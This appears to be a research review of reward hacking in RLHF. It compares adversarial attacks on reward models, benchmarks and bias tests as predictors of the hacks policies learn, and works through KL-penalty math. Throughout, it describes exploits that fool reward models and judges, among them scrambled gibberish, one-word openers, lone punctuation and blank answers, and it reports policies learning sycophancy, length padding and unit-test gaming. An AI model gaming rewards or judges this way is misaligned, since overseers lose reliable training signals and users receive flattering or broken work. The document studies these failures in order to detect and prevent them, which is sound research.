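The attacker in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* is even further from an ordinary policy. It writes a normal response, and then a fixed mapping turns each token into a different one before the reward model scores the result. There is no KL penalty. Against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, the scrambled text eventually scored 43.78 on average, while answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.48. All 800 of the attacker's responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

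An ordinary policy has no such mapping, so it would have to start writing gibberish unaided. Random tokens scored −3.42 on average, and none of the random sequences beat GPT-5's answer. In a second version of the attack, the successful gibberish averaged 33.64. When the researchers cut these responses short, the first 1,792 tokens scored only about 7, and the score passed 30 only at the full 2,048 tokens. A policy that wrote only part of this text would probably score lower than it did with a normal answer, so training would discourage it. Nobody trained an ordinary policy on the same reward model to check this.

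Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, keep their attacks fluent. At each step, their method considers the most likely next tokens under a language model and picks the one that moves the reward model's score in the wrong direction, favoring likelier tokens. This should make the attacks more like text a policy might sample. However, to find bad answers with high scores, they start from a policy trained on reversed preferences, which no developer would use as a starting point for RLHF.

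The closest attacker to ordinary training is the "Hacker" of Beigi and colleagues. Its objective is to maximise the average of

R(x, y) + 0.5 · log A(x, y) − 0.1 · KL

where R is the reward model's score and A is the output of an "Auditor", an activation classifier that reads the reward model's internal state and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. Without the middle term this would be standard RLHF.

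The Hacker behaves much like an ordinary RLHF policy. When trained on all three of the study's tasks, it gave sycophantic answers 68.9% of the time and gamed 59.7% of coding problems. Ordinary RLHF policies, which were simply trained on the reward, did both slightly more often, rising from 36.2% to 72.4% for sycophancy and from 4.2% to 61.3% for coding.

This agreement is weak evidence that an attacker could identify a hack in advance, because Beigi and colleagues chose the hacks themselves. They describe sycophancy, length bias and code gaming as canonical, and they built a task and a metric around each one. In the coding task, the policy could see the unit tests, and GPT-4 classified whether it had gamed them. The Hacker's reward had no explicit term for sycophancy or unit tests, so the Hacker did learn these behaviours from the reward model's scores. But the experiment measured only the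 chosen hacks, so it would have missed any others the Hacker learned, such as ending every answer with a proverb.

An attacker with nearly the same objective as RLHF will tend to find the same hacks, but running it is nearly the same as running RLHF. An attacker with a different objective adds information that a trial run wouldn't provide, but that information seems less likely to concern the hacks that a policy will learn.

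### Does a successful patch show that the exploits mattered?

There is an indirect argument that the exploits matter even if they look odd: if adding them to a reward model's training data makes later policies hack less, then policies must have been relying on those exploits or something closely related.

Bukharin and colleagues did see less hacking with their retrained reward models. Policies kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as in conventional RLHF. In the synthetic setting, the best gold score rose only a little, but the later decline mostly disappeared.

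However, the experiments don't link this gain to the exploits in the table above. Those exploits came from the three large reward models, which the researchers did not retrain. For the training runs, they used reward models with 8 billion parameters, and they don't describe what the attacker found on those. They report that policies trained with the retrained models showed little of the usual growth in length. If the attacks were longer than the preferred responses, the new pairs could have taught the reward model not to favour length. Comparing the average lengths of attacks and preferred responses would test this.

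A control in the same paper is more damaging to the argument. It uses the RRM method, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues designed without any attack. For each prompt, RRM borrows responses that were written for other prompts. When the reward model compares an on-topic response with a borrowed one, the training label says that the on-topic response wins. When it compares two borrowed responses, the label is a tie. A long answer in bold type now wins under its own prompt and loses under someone else's, so its length and formatting are worth less as clues. (The original pairs stay in the data, so a flexible reward model could still learn to favour length among on-topic answers.)

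Bukharin and colleagues tried these borrowed responses as attacks, and none succeeded because the reward model already scored every one below the on-topic response. Yet when they trained policies, they found RRM "quite a strong baseline." Liu, Xiong and colleagues had earlier found large gains from RRM too. Using DPO, which trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected responses, they raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2 from 33.46% to 52.49%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also reports better policies after adding pairs built from a causal graph of answer attributes rather than from an attack.

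So extra training pairs can reduce hacking without containing any exploits. They might do this by making the reward model rely less on superficial features in general, and the attacker's pairs might work the same way. In that case, the patch's success would not be evidence of which exploits policies learn.

Adv-RM gave much more stable training than RRM, and Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that the particular adversarial examples matter, not just the extra data. That's reasonable, but adversarial examples also change the reward model more because it gets them badly wrong, whether or not they resemble the hacks that policies learn. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(m), where m is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's. This factor is 0.007 for a borrowed response that already trails by 5 points and 0.88 for an attack that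 leads by 2 points, over 100 times as much.

Pathmanathan and Huang's results fit this general explanation. They retrained reward models on the failures their method found, then tested them on four other changes (verbosity, capital letters, repetition and misspellings). On average, the retrained models held up better than RRM. But some of the failures in the training data were good answers scored too low, which a policy cannot exploit. Pathmanathan and Huang also report mainly that the resulting policies' quality was preserved, so their experiments don't show that the patches removed a learned hack.

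### Some evidence that the choice of exploit matters

Beigi and colleagues compared several defences on the same tasks, including two that retrain the reward model on exploits. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
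| Reward model retrained on Adv-RM's exploits | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor trained on random negative examples | 49.2% | 238 | 39.6% |
| Auditor trained on selected Hacker exploits | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Averaging several reward models, which uses no exploits, achieved 80–89% of the reduction that came from retraining on Adv-RM's exploits. Averaging is an imperfect control, though, because it cancels errors on which reward models disagree, and Adv-RM is designed to find those same errors.

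Retraining on the Hacker's exploits did better than retraining on Adv-RM's in all three columns of the table. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the Hacker finds more targeted exploits. The result would make sense if retraining works better on exploits that resemble what policies do, since the Hacker is almost an RLHF policy. But the gaps are only 4 or 5 percentage points, and the table has no error margins.

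The last two rows come closer to a controlled test. In this defence, the reward model stays the same and the Auditor reduces the reward for responses it classifies as exploits. An Auditor trained on random negative examples barely recognised exploits (AUC 0.58), but sycophancy still fell from 67.6% to 49.2%, about half of the full Auditor's improvement over no defence. This may be partly because reducing rewards for all responses makes the KL penalty relatively stronger.

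Training with the Auditor also included a KL penalty, so the fairer baseline is the KL penalty alone. Relative to that baseline, the random version achieved only 26% of the full Auditor's benefit on sycophancy, 22% on length and 16% on code gaming. If the two KL penalties were similarly strong, most of the Auditor's benefit beyond the penalty depended on learning from real exploits. This is the best evidence for the argument from patching, though it concerns an added classifier rather than a repaired reward model.

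Training the Auditor on the matching exploit mattered much less for length than for code. Without a defence, responses in this part of the study averaged 347 tokens. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced the average to 178, and one trained on length bias reduced it to 162. On code gaming, the sycophancy Auditor reduced the rate from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. A team that tested only length bias could have patched sycophancy, seen responses get shorter, and wrongly concluded that sycophancy had made them long.

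### Stronger training against attacks did not produce better policies

If policies learn the exploits that a patch removes, a stronger patch should usually help more. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* offers a rough test. It used small automatic edits to responses instead of an attacker policy, such as misspelling words, swapping tokens and inserting sentences, and penalised the reward model whenever an edited response outscored the original. It also added small perturbations to the model's numerical representation of the text. It trained reward models with this mixture at medium and high strength.

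Policies trained on the hardened reward models beat those trained on the ordinary one, winning about 46% of comparisons scored by a language-model judge and losing 39–43%, with the rest tied. The medium- and high-strength versions did not differ significantly. The medium version won 45.6% to 43.4% at the weaker KL setting, and the high version won 43.2% to 42.1% at the stronger setting.

This only slightly favours general regularisation. The total gain from hardening was 4 to 7 percentage points, so a difference between two strengths would be hard to detect. The medium version could also have removed most of the exploits that mattered.

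On a smaller version of the reward model, an attack that swaps words for plausible alternatives still pushed a rejected response above the chosen one in 97.0% of cases after the combined training at medium strength, compared with 99.3% before. The attack needed 83 edits on average, up from 49. Evidently, a reward model can become a better training target even though an attack allowed enough edits still succeeds against it almost every time.

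It is also unclear how much hacking there was to prevent. The researchers infer a reduction from the judge's preferences and from policies staying closer to the starting policy, but they don't identify any particular hack. A policy that moves less has less opportunity to hack, however good the reward model is. They don't compare their results with those from an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy equally close to the start.

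### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment would begin with ordinary RLHF. A team trains several policies against an unpatched reward model and lists the hacks they learn. It then runs an attacker on the same reward model and sorts the attacker's exploits into those that some policy learned and those that none did. The next step is to retrain the reward model in four separate versions, each with the same number of extra pairs:

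- attacker exploits that policies also learned
- attacker exploits that no policy learned
- borrowed off-topic responses, as in RRM
- hacks taken from the policies themselves

The second version, which uses exploits that no policy learned, is the important control. These exploits can be matched to the first group in length and in how badly the reward model misjudges them, so the two groups differ mainly in whether policies use them. Off-topic responses control only for the amount of data, because the reward model already ranks them correctly. The fourth version gives an idea of how much a perfectly targeted patch could achieve.

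The team would then train new policies on each version, with several random seeds, and count each hack separately at equal distances from the starting policy. Suppose the original policies learned to pad their answers with lists, and the attacker found both padded lists and missing punctuation. If the choice of exploit matters, patching the padded lists should remove that hack and leave the others largely unchanged, while patching the missing punctuation should have no more effect than the off-topic responses. If patches work as general regularisation, either one should delay all the hacks by about the same amount. Results from Beigi and colleagues suggest that the answer may differ between hacks, with length responding to almost any patch and code gaming responding mainly to a patch that targets it.

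If the first group is empty, the attacker has failed to predict the policies' hacks, and the team can skip the retraining. Bukharin and colleagues could have started this check with the outputs they already had. A few lines of code would count how often the over-optimised policies repeated the prompt or left out punctuation.

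## Do bias tests and benchmark scores predict what training does to a policy?

Most teams choose a reward model by looking up its score on a public benchmark or testing whether it overrates a familiar surface feature such as length. These checks take less work than training an attacker. Benchmark scores identify badly broken reward models, but they are a poor guide to which decent ones will do best in training. Tests for specific biases look more promising, although researchers wrote the best-known ones after training had already revealed the hack.

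### The same benchmark, two uses

A reward model benchmark is a set of prompts with responses of known quality. The score is how often the reward model prefers the right response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Testing a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes.

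Malik and colleagues then compared the scores with how well the reward models performed in use. For best-of-n sampling, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT. The benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

The reinforcement learning experiments used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The trained policies were then tested on nine tasks, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1.

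| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

"Matched" here means that the reward model was built from the same model family as the policy and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues call these reward models "on-policy", but the term refers to how they were built and trained, not to whether they score on-policy outputs.

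The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The positive correlation therefore depends entirely on those three models, which no team would consider using.

The nine matched reward models are the fairest test, because they differ less in other ways. Their benchmark scores span almost 19 points but their PPO results span only 1.2, and the two have a correlation of −0.26. Two of the nine have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies ended 0.8 points apart, at 59.5 and 60.3. This suggests that the spread in PPO results may be mostly noise, which would leave little real difference for any benchmark to predict.

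The mismatched group is more worrying. Its five reward models include the three with the highest benchmark scores of all 17, but within the group, the higher a model's benchmark score, the worse its PPO result. The top scorer, which a team choosing by leaderboard would have picked, scored 72.6 but produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely better than no training. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with three other benchmarks, so switching leaderboards wouldn't have helped. They advise using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model on one's own base model, which seems right.

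In the best-of-16 test, the three mismatched reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose better responses than any matched reward model did. Those responses came from the same model that PPO started from, so it is less likely that the mismatched reward models did poorly in PPO because they misjudged text in the Tulu model's style. More likely causes are the different prompts used in PPO, the responses the policy wrote once it had changed, or the spacing of the scores. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with the KL penalty's weight cut from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. But that cut would only make up for scores spread about 1.5 times too narrowly.

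For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found across a variety of training settings, which limits what their results can show about hacking. A policy that peaks at 60 and then drops because it starts hacking gets the same score as one that peaks at 60 and stays there. The narrow range of scores for matched reward models is therefore evidence that they can all bring a policy to about the same peak, but they may still differ in how soon the policy would start to exploit them.

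### Accuracy, and the spread of scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theory of why accuracy matters less in training than in best-of-n sampling. They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, and they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

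The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

V = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

where y is a response sampled from the policy and r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt x. If the policy's responses all score about the same, V is close to zero, and training has almost nothing to tell it which responses to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is averaged over the training prompts at the start. This applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score.

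Suppose a policy writes good answers half the time, mediocre ones half the time, and gibberish almost never. Reward model A scores these 0.9, 0.8 and −1. It ranks everything correctly, but V is only 0.0025 because it uses most of its range on text the policy almost never writes. Reward model B scores them 0.9, −0.9 and 0.95. It wrongly scores gibberish above a good answer, but V is 0.81, and the theorem's minimum time is about seven times shorter than with A. B would fail an adversarial probe that A would pass, but B could well produce the better policy in a short run, as long as the policy didn't happen to write gibberish.

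Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
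|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Squeezed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Ranking the five trained reward models by accuracy on UltraFeedback almost reverses their ranking by accuracy on the policy's own responses. During training, the reward model scores only the policy's responses, so UltraFeedback accuracy is the wrong measure. Razin and colleagues report that reward models were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking when their accuracy was high on UltraFeedback but low on the policy's responses.

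After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations are weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because there were only six reward models and one of them, the squeezed model, was built to be perfectly accurate but slow, which pulls both correlations down. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's responses and reward variance fall together, so it's hard to tell which explains the gain.

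All of these correlations concern early progress, not hacking. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance may be a warning sign when accuracy is low. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and its own score rose the most in training, but the true reward did not rise to match. It also had the lowest score of the four on the original RewardBench (65.4, against 90.9 for the best), so the benchmark did identify a bad choice here. But the reward model that gave the best result varied with the starting policy, so no single leaderboard could have ranked the four correctly for every policy.

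A reward model can be very accurate on the policy's own responses and still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the starting policy is a worthless hack that scores one point above the rest, and the reward model ranks everything else correctly. Its accuracy on random pairs of responses is 99.98%. With β = 0.1, a one-point lead raises the odds about 22,000-fold, as it did for the compliments, so the policy that maximises the RLHF objective writes the hack 69% of the time. The policy's regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best available policy, is large even though the reward model's average error was tiny. If the hack had started at one response in ten million, it would have reached only 0.2%. A low enough error therefore does protect the policy, but how low depends on β and the hack's lead, neither of which is included in an accuracy score.

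### Does it help to check the reasons?

Some reward models write out a judgement before choosing between two responses, so a benchmark can also check whether the judgement makes sense. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) began by comparing two such models with similar label accuracy, the share of correct choices. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons with written comments, RRM-32B scored 74.7% and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, and their scores differed by less than a point on two other benchmarks. When Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's quality improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

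The difference was in the reasons the reward models gave for their choices. If a user says their presentation went badly, a reward model might correctly prefer a comforting reply, but only because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to compare each written judgement with a reference judgement. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained with a reward model that chooses for bad reasons can learn to add bullet points without comforting the user.

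They then defined a fidelity score as the share of all pairs where both the choice and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, fidelity correlated at 0.947 with the average result after RLHF, while label accuracy correlated at only 0.366. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.963 for fidelity, and 0.382 and 0.220 for label accuracy.

The gap is large, but it rests on very few reward models. Lai and colleagues don't state how many, but their published scores reproduce the correlations if there were seven: the six whose RLHF results they tabulate, plus RRM-32B, whose policy would have averaged about 54.8. Without RRM-32B, the HelpSteer3 correlation for label accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.81, and the one for fidelity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Most of the fidelity score's advantage thus comes from one reward model. RRM-32B is also the case that led them to look at the reasons,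 so its collapse can't count as a successful prediction.

The other six aren't very independent either, because they are two Qwen models and four reward models that Lai and colleagues trained from them. Two of the four were rewarded only for correct choices, and two were also rewarded for matching reasons. Policies trained with the latter two scored highest, at 59.7 and 61.7, which is decent evidence that training for better reasons helps. The fidelity score was less good at predicting smaller differences between policies. Rewarding correct choices alone lowered Qwen3-14B's fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but its policy's score rose from 59.1 to 59.4. For the smaller Qwen model, the same training raised fidelity by 0.9 points, but the policy's score fell by 0.5 points. Differences this small could be due to chance.

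The training runs also penalized answers much longer than a reference answer. This presumably suppressed overly long answers, one of the most common hacks in RLHF, so the experiment does not show whether the fidelity score would predict that hack.

Checking reasons is still more promising than measuring plain accuracy, because it targets the cues the reward model relies on, which a policy can learn to produce. A next step would be to compute the fidelity score for a dozen reward models from different developers and publish the predicted order before training the policies.

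Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim on weaker evidence in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers the answer that suits a particular user, and they call the score a "faithful predictor" of how the reward model will steer a policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and the results of PPO on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters was 0.37. A random ordering of six models would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

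Two earlier benchmarks for personalisation did worse, at 0.03 and 0.14, but the comparison favours the new benchmark because Ma and colleagues tested the trained policies on its questions and with its criteria. They defend the rankings with confidence intervals of about three percentage points on each reward model's accuracy. Those intervals reflect the number of questions, around a thousand per subject area. The correlation is uncertain because there were only six reward models, and adding questions wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

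### Length, the hack everyone already knew about

A bias test is narrower than a benchmark. It checks for a specific tendency, such as giving longer answers higher scores, so it can identify a particular hack. Length is the best-studied example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

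| Dataset | Correlation of score with length | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |
| Stack (technical answers) | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |

To get the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, responses of a given length scored hardly any better after PPO, so almost all of the gain came from longer responses. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for standard PPO.

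The three datasets rank in the same order by the reward model's correlation with length as by relative growth in response length. A useful bias test should produce matching orders, but three items would match by chance one time in six. Stack's responses also had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit before training.

More importantly, Singhal and colleagues set out to explain a known effect, not to forecast one. They cite papers going back to 2020 that had noticed longer outputs after RLHF. Their work is good evidence that the reward models caused the increase, but it can't show whether someone who had only the reward models, in 2019 say, would have thought to test for length before formatting, flattery, rare words or any other feature a reward model might overrate.

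The results of a bias test can also be hard to act on. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. On RLCD, balancing the data barely changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62).

### Replies with nothing in them

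Contentless replies also appeared in training before they were made into a test. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a training run that collapsed while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was judging the policy's answers against reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it ended up writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then built a test from these openers and ran it on other judges, but for Qwen2.5-72B the test explains a hack that had already happened.

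The researchers found the punctuation half of the test differently, by probing after the collapse. On a set of general questions, a lone colon fooled Qwen2.5-72B 49.2% of the time, and the three English openers fooled it 67.0% to 70.5% of the time. The policy had therefore settled on the more successful kind of reply, but openers also resemble how models normally begin an answer, so the success rate may not be the reason. Training a policy against another judge, LLaMA3-70B, would help to separate these explanations, because a lone comma fooled that judge 79.7% of the time, more often than any of the openers. The policy should drift towards punctuation if the success rate determines what it learns, but should still write openers if it favours the way models normally begin.

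Such a test can expose weaknesses that ordinary evaluation misses. Two judges in the study agreed equally well with GPT-4o on ordinary responses (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On one set of questions, "Thought process:" fooled one judge 10.9% of the time and the other 2.0%. The more robust judge had been trained on 20,000 extra examples in which the response stopped after its opening sentence.

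Trying an empty answer first might also have given warning about general-verifier, the judge that policies hacked even though Li and colleagues' transferred strings rarely fooled it. A single blank space fooled a verifier of that name on 66.8% of the problems in MATH.

### When an old test can still make a forecast

A test can predict the effects of a training run only if it is done before the run. A test for openers, written in July 2025, came after the run that inspired it, so it couldn't predict that run. The same test could produce a forecast for a reward model that nobody had yet trained a policy against. The Qwen process reward model that later rewarded an empty opening sentence would have been a good case if someone had run the test and recorded a prediction before training.

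Such forecasts have to be more accurate than simply predicting the same known hacks every time. Responses grew longer on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, so always predicting longer responses would have been right each time without any testing. A length test is useful only if it helps predict which reward models will cause more growth, or which won't cause any. The same is true of tests for openers and flattery. A list of known hacks may predict those hacks well, but it can't predict one that nobody has seen.

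Researchers can also write tests that don't start from a known hack. *reWordBench* (2025) changes reward model inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the meaning or the ranking of responses, such as paraphrasing, and finds that top reward models are brittle under even minor changes. It also reports that reward models regularised to be more consistent led to better outputs when used for alignment, as judged by language models.

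This is encouraging, but it is evidence about a repair, so it is ambiguous in the same way as evidence from patches built from attacker exploits. To show that the test itself predicts hacking, one would have to train policies on unrepaired reward models that differ in consistency and see whether they hack the less consistent ones sooner. Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing result is a reason to run the consistency test on the policy's own responses rather than on ordinary text.

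## Why does training reach different outputs from an adversarial search?

An adversarial search looks for high-scoring bad responses, whether or not the policy would write them. Training starts from the responses the policy already writes and makes the high-scoring ones more common. With a KL penalty, one can calculate how rare an exploit must be for training not to reach it.

### What the KL penalty puts out of reach

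For a given prompt, the best policy under the RLHF objective assigns each response y a probability π(y), and these probabilities sum to one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint gives the quantity to maximise:

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ(Σ π(y) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives

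π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) follows the same steps and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007.

Dividing the formula for an exploit by the formula for an ordinary response cancels Z(x):

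odds after training = odds before training × exp(ΔR/β)

Here ΔR is how much higher the exploit scores than the ordinary response. With β = 0.5 and ΔR = 5, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The factor depends only on the ratio ΔR/β, so it is the same as for the compliments, which scored one point higher at β = 0.1. An exploit that starts at one in 1,000 responses again ends up at 96%.

A token attack might produce a string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of e^−10, or about one in 22,000, under the starting policy. Each token's negative natural log-probability is then 10, measured in nats, and the whole string has a probability of e^−1000. The same five-point lead raises its odds only to e^−990, so the best policy still almost never writes it. The string would need a lead of 500 points to reach even odds.

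The chance that training finds an exploit depends on the combined probability of all the responses that share it. An enormous number of responses could start with a compliment, for example, while an exploit that uses an optimised string may be limited to that string and a few close variants.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula also applies to verifiers. But a verifier usually gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a hack that passes gets the same reward as a correct solution. The optimal policy produces both more often than the starting policy does, but the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose β = 0.1 and the starting policy solves a problem 1% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time. The optimal policy then solves it 90% of the time and hacks it 9% of the time. If the starting policy hacks a harder problem just as often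 but solves it only once in 100,000 attempts, the optimal policy hacks it 95% of the time. A probe of the verifier would find the same loophole in both cases.

In practice, the penalty often provides limited protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at every weight. This is unsurprising given the formula, because even a weight of 0.1 allows a hack's odds to increase 22,000-fold if it scores one point higher than the alternative. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but significantly reduced performance.

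### Training without the penalty

Some developers drop the penalty altogether. As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses to which the starting policy gives any probability. A language model normally gives every string some probability, so the optimal policy would produce the 100-token string if it scored highest. In practice, training does not reach this optimum because the run is too short and the policy must sample the string before training can reinforce it.

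In the simplest model of training, each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηA) and rescales. A is the response's advantage, its score minus the policy's average, and η is the step size. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that this is the best step when the penalty applies to distance from the current policy instead of the starting one. If an exploit has probability p and leads every other response by ΔR, each step adds ηΔR to its log-odds:

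log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + ηΔR · t

where p₀ is the baseline frequency and t the number of steps. The log-odds are zero when the exploit makes up half of the responses, so the time to reach 50% is

t = log((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (ηΔR)

With ηΔR = 0.05, an exploit that starts at one in 1,000 takes 138 steps, one that starts at one in a million takes 276, and the 100-token string takes 20,000. Comparing this with the previous formula shows that t steps without a penalty give the same policy as the optimum with β = 1/(ηt), so in this model, training for twice as long is equivalent to halving β.

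This model is too generous to rare exploits because it updates every response in line with its advantage, whether or not the policy has written it. A policy gradient learns from samples, so a response that appears half as often gets half the push. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the result for any two outcomes i and j:

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

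where a is an outcome's advantage. If j stands for everything except the exploit, the right-hand side becomes 2p(1 − p)ΔR, which is tiny when p is tiny. GRPO is less extreme because it divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO gives a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)) if the exploit is the only kind of response that passes.

| Model of training | Growth rate of the exploit's log-odds | Time to 50% from one in a million, relative to one in 1,000 |
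|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | Proportional to ΔR | 2 times as long |
| GRPO, pass/fail reward | Proportional to √(p(1 − p)) | 32 times as long |
| Plain policy gradient | Proportional to p(1 − p)ΔR | 990 times as long |

All three are averages over infinitely many samples. A run that samples 512 responses per step for 150 steps draws 76,800 in total. An exploit with a baseline frequency of one in 1,000 will turn up about every second step. At one in a million, it has a 7% chance of appearing at all, unless something else makes it more common first. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift. The noise may partly explain why only five of ten otherwise identical runs on MATH collapsed with Li and colleagues' judge.

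Sampling can also reverse a probe's ranking. Suppose exploit A scores one point above ordinary answers and appears once in 100 responses, while exploit B scores five points above them and appears once in 100,000. A probe that ranks exploits by score would put B first, but a plain policy gradient would initially push 200 times as strongly toward A. B could still displace A later because it scores four points higher, but only if the run lasts long enough for B to appear.

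Under GRPO, the size of the lead can matter even less. If seven of the eight responses in a group have the same score and the eighth is an exploit that scores higher, the exploit's standardised advantage is √7, about 2.6, whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10. The lead matters only relative to the spread of the other scores, which a probe of individual responses does not measure.

### Responses that rise without being sampled

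A language model can learn an output that never appears during training, because it uses the same parameters for all its responses, so rewarding one also changes the probability of others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out how this affects the balance between hacks and correct answers among the responses that a fixed verifier accepts.

They write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The log-odds of a hack against a correct answer then grow in proportion to

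(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²

where q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The first term, which they call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. For example, a policy that learns to format its code so that the tests can run it may also become more likely to return stored answers in that format. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows as hacks become more common.

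So the ratio of hacks to correct answers, which stays constant at the KL-penalised optimum, can change during actual training. Leakage can also be negative, in which case honest learning suppresses the hacks. The sign depends on both the policy's parameters and the verifier, so probing the verifier alone can't determine it. The equation describes an idealised policy that follows the exact gradient, but the same mechanism should operate in real training.

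### One success, or a habit that pays

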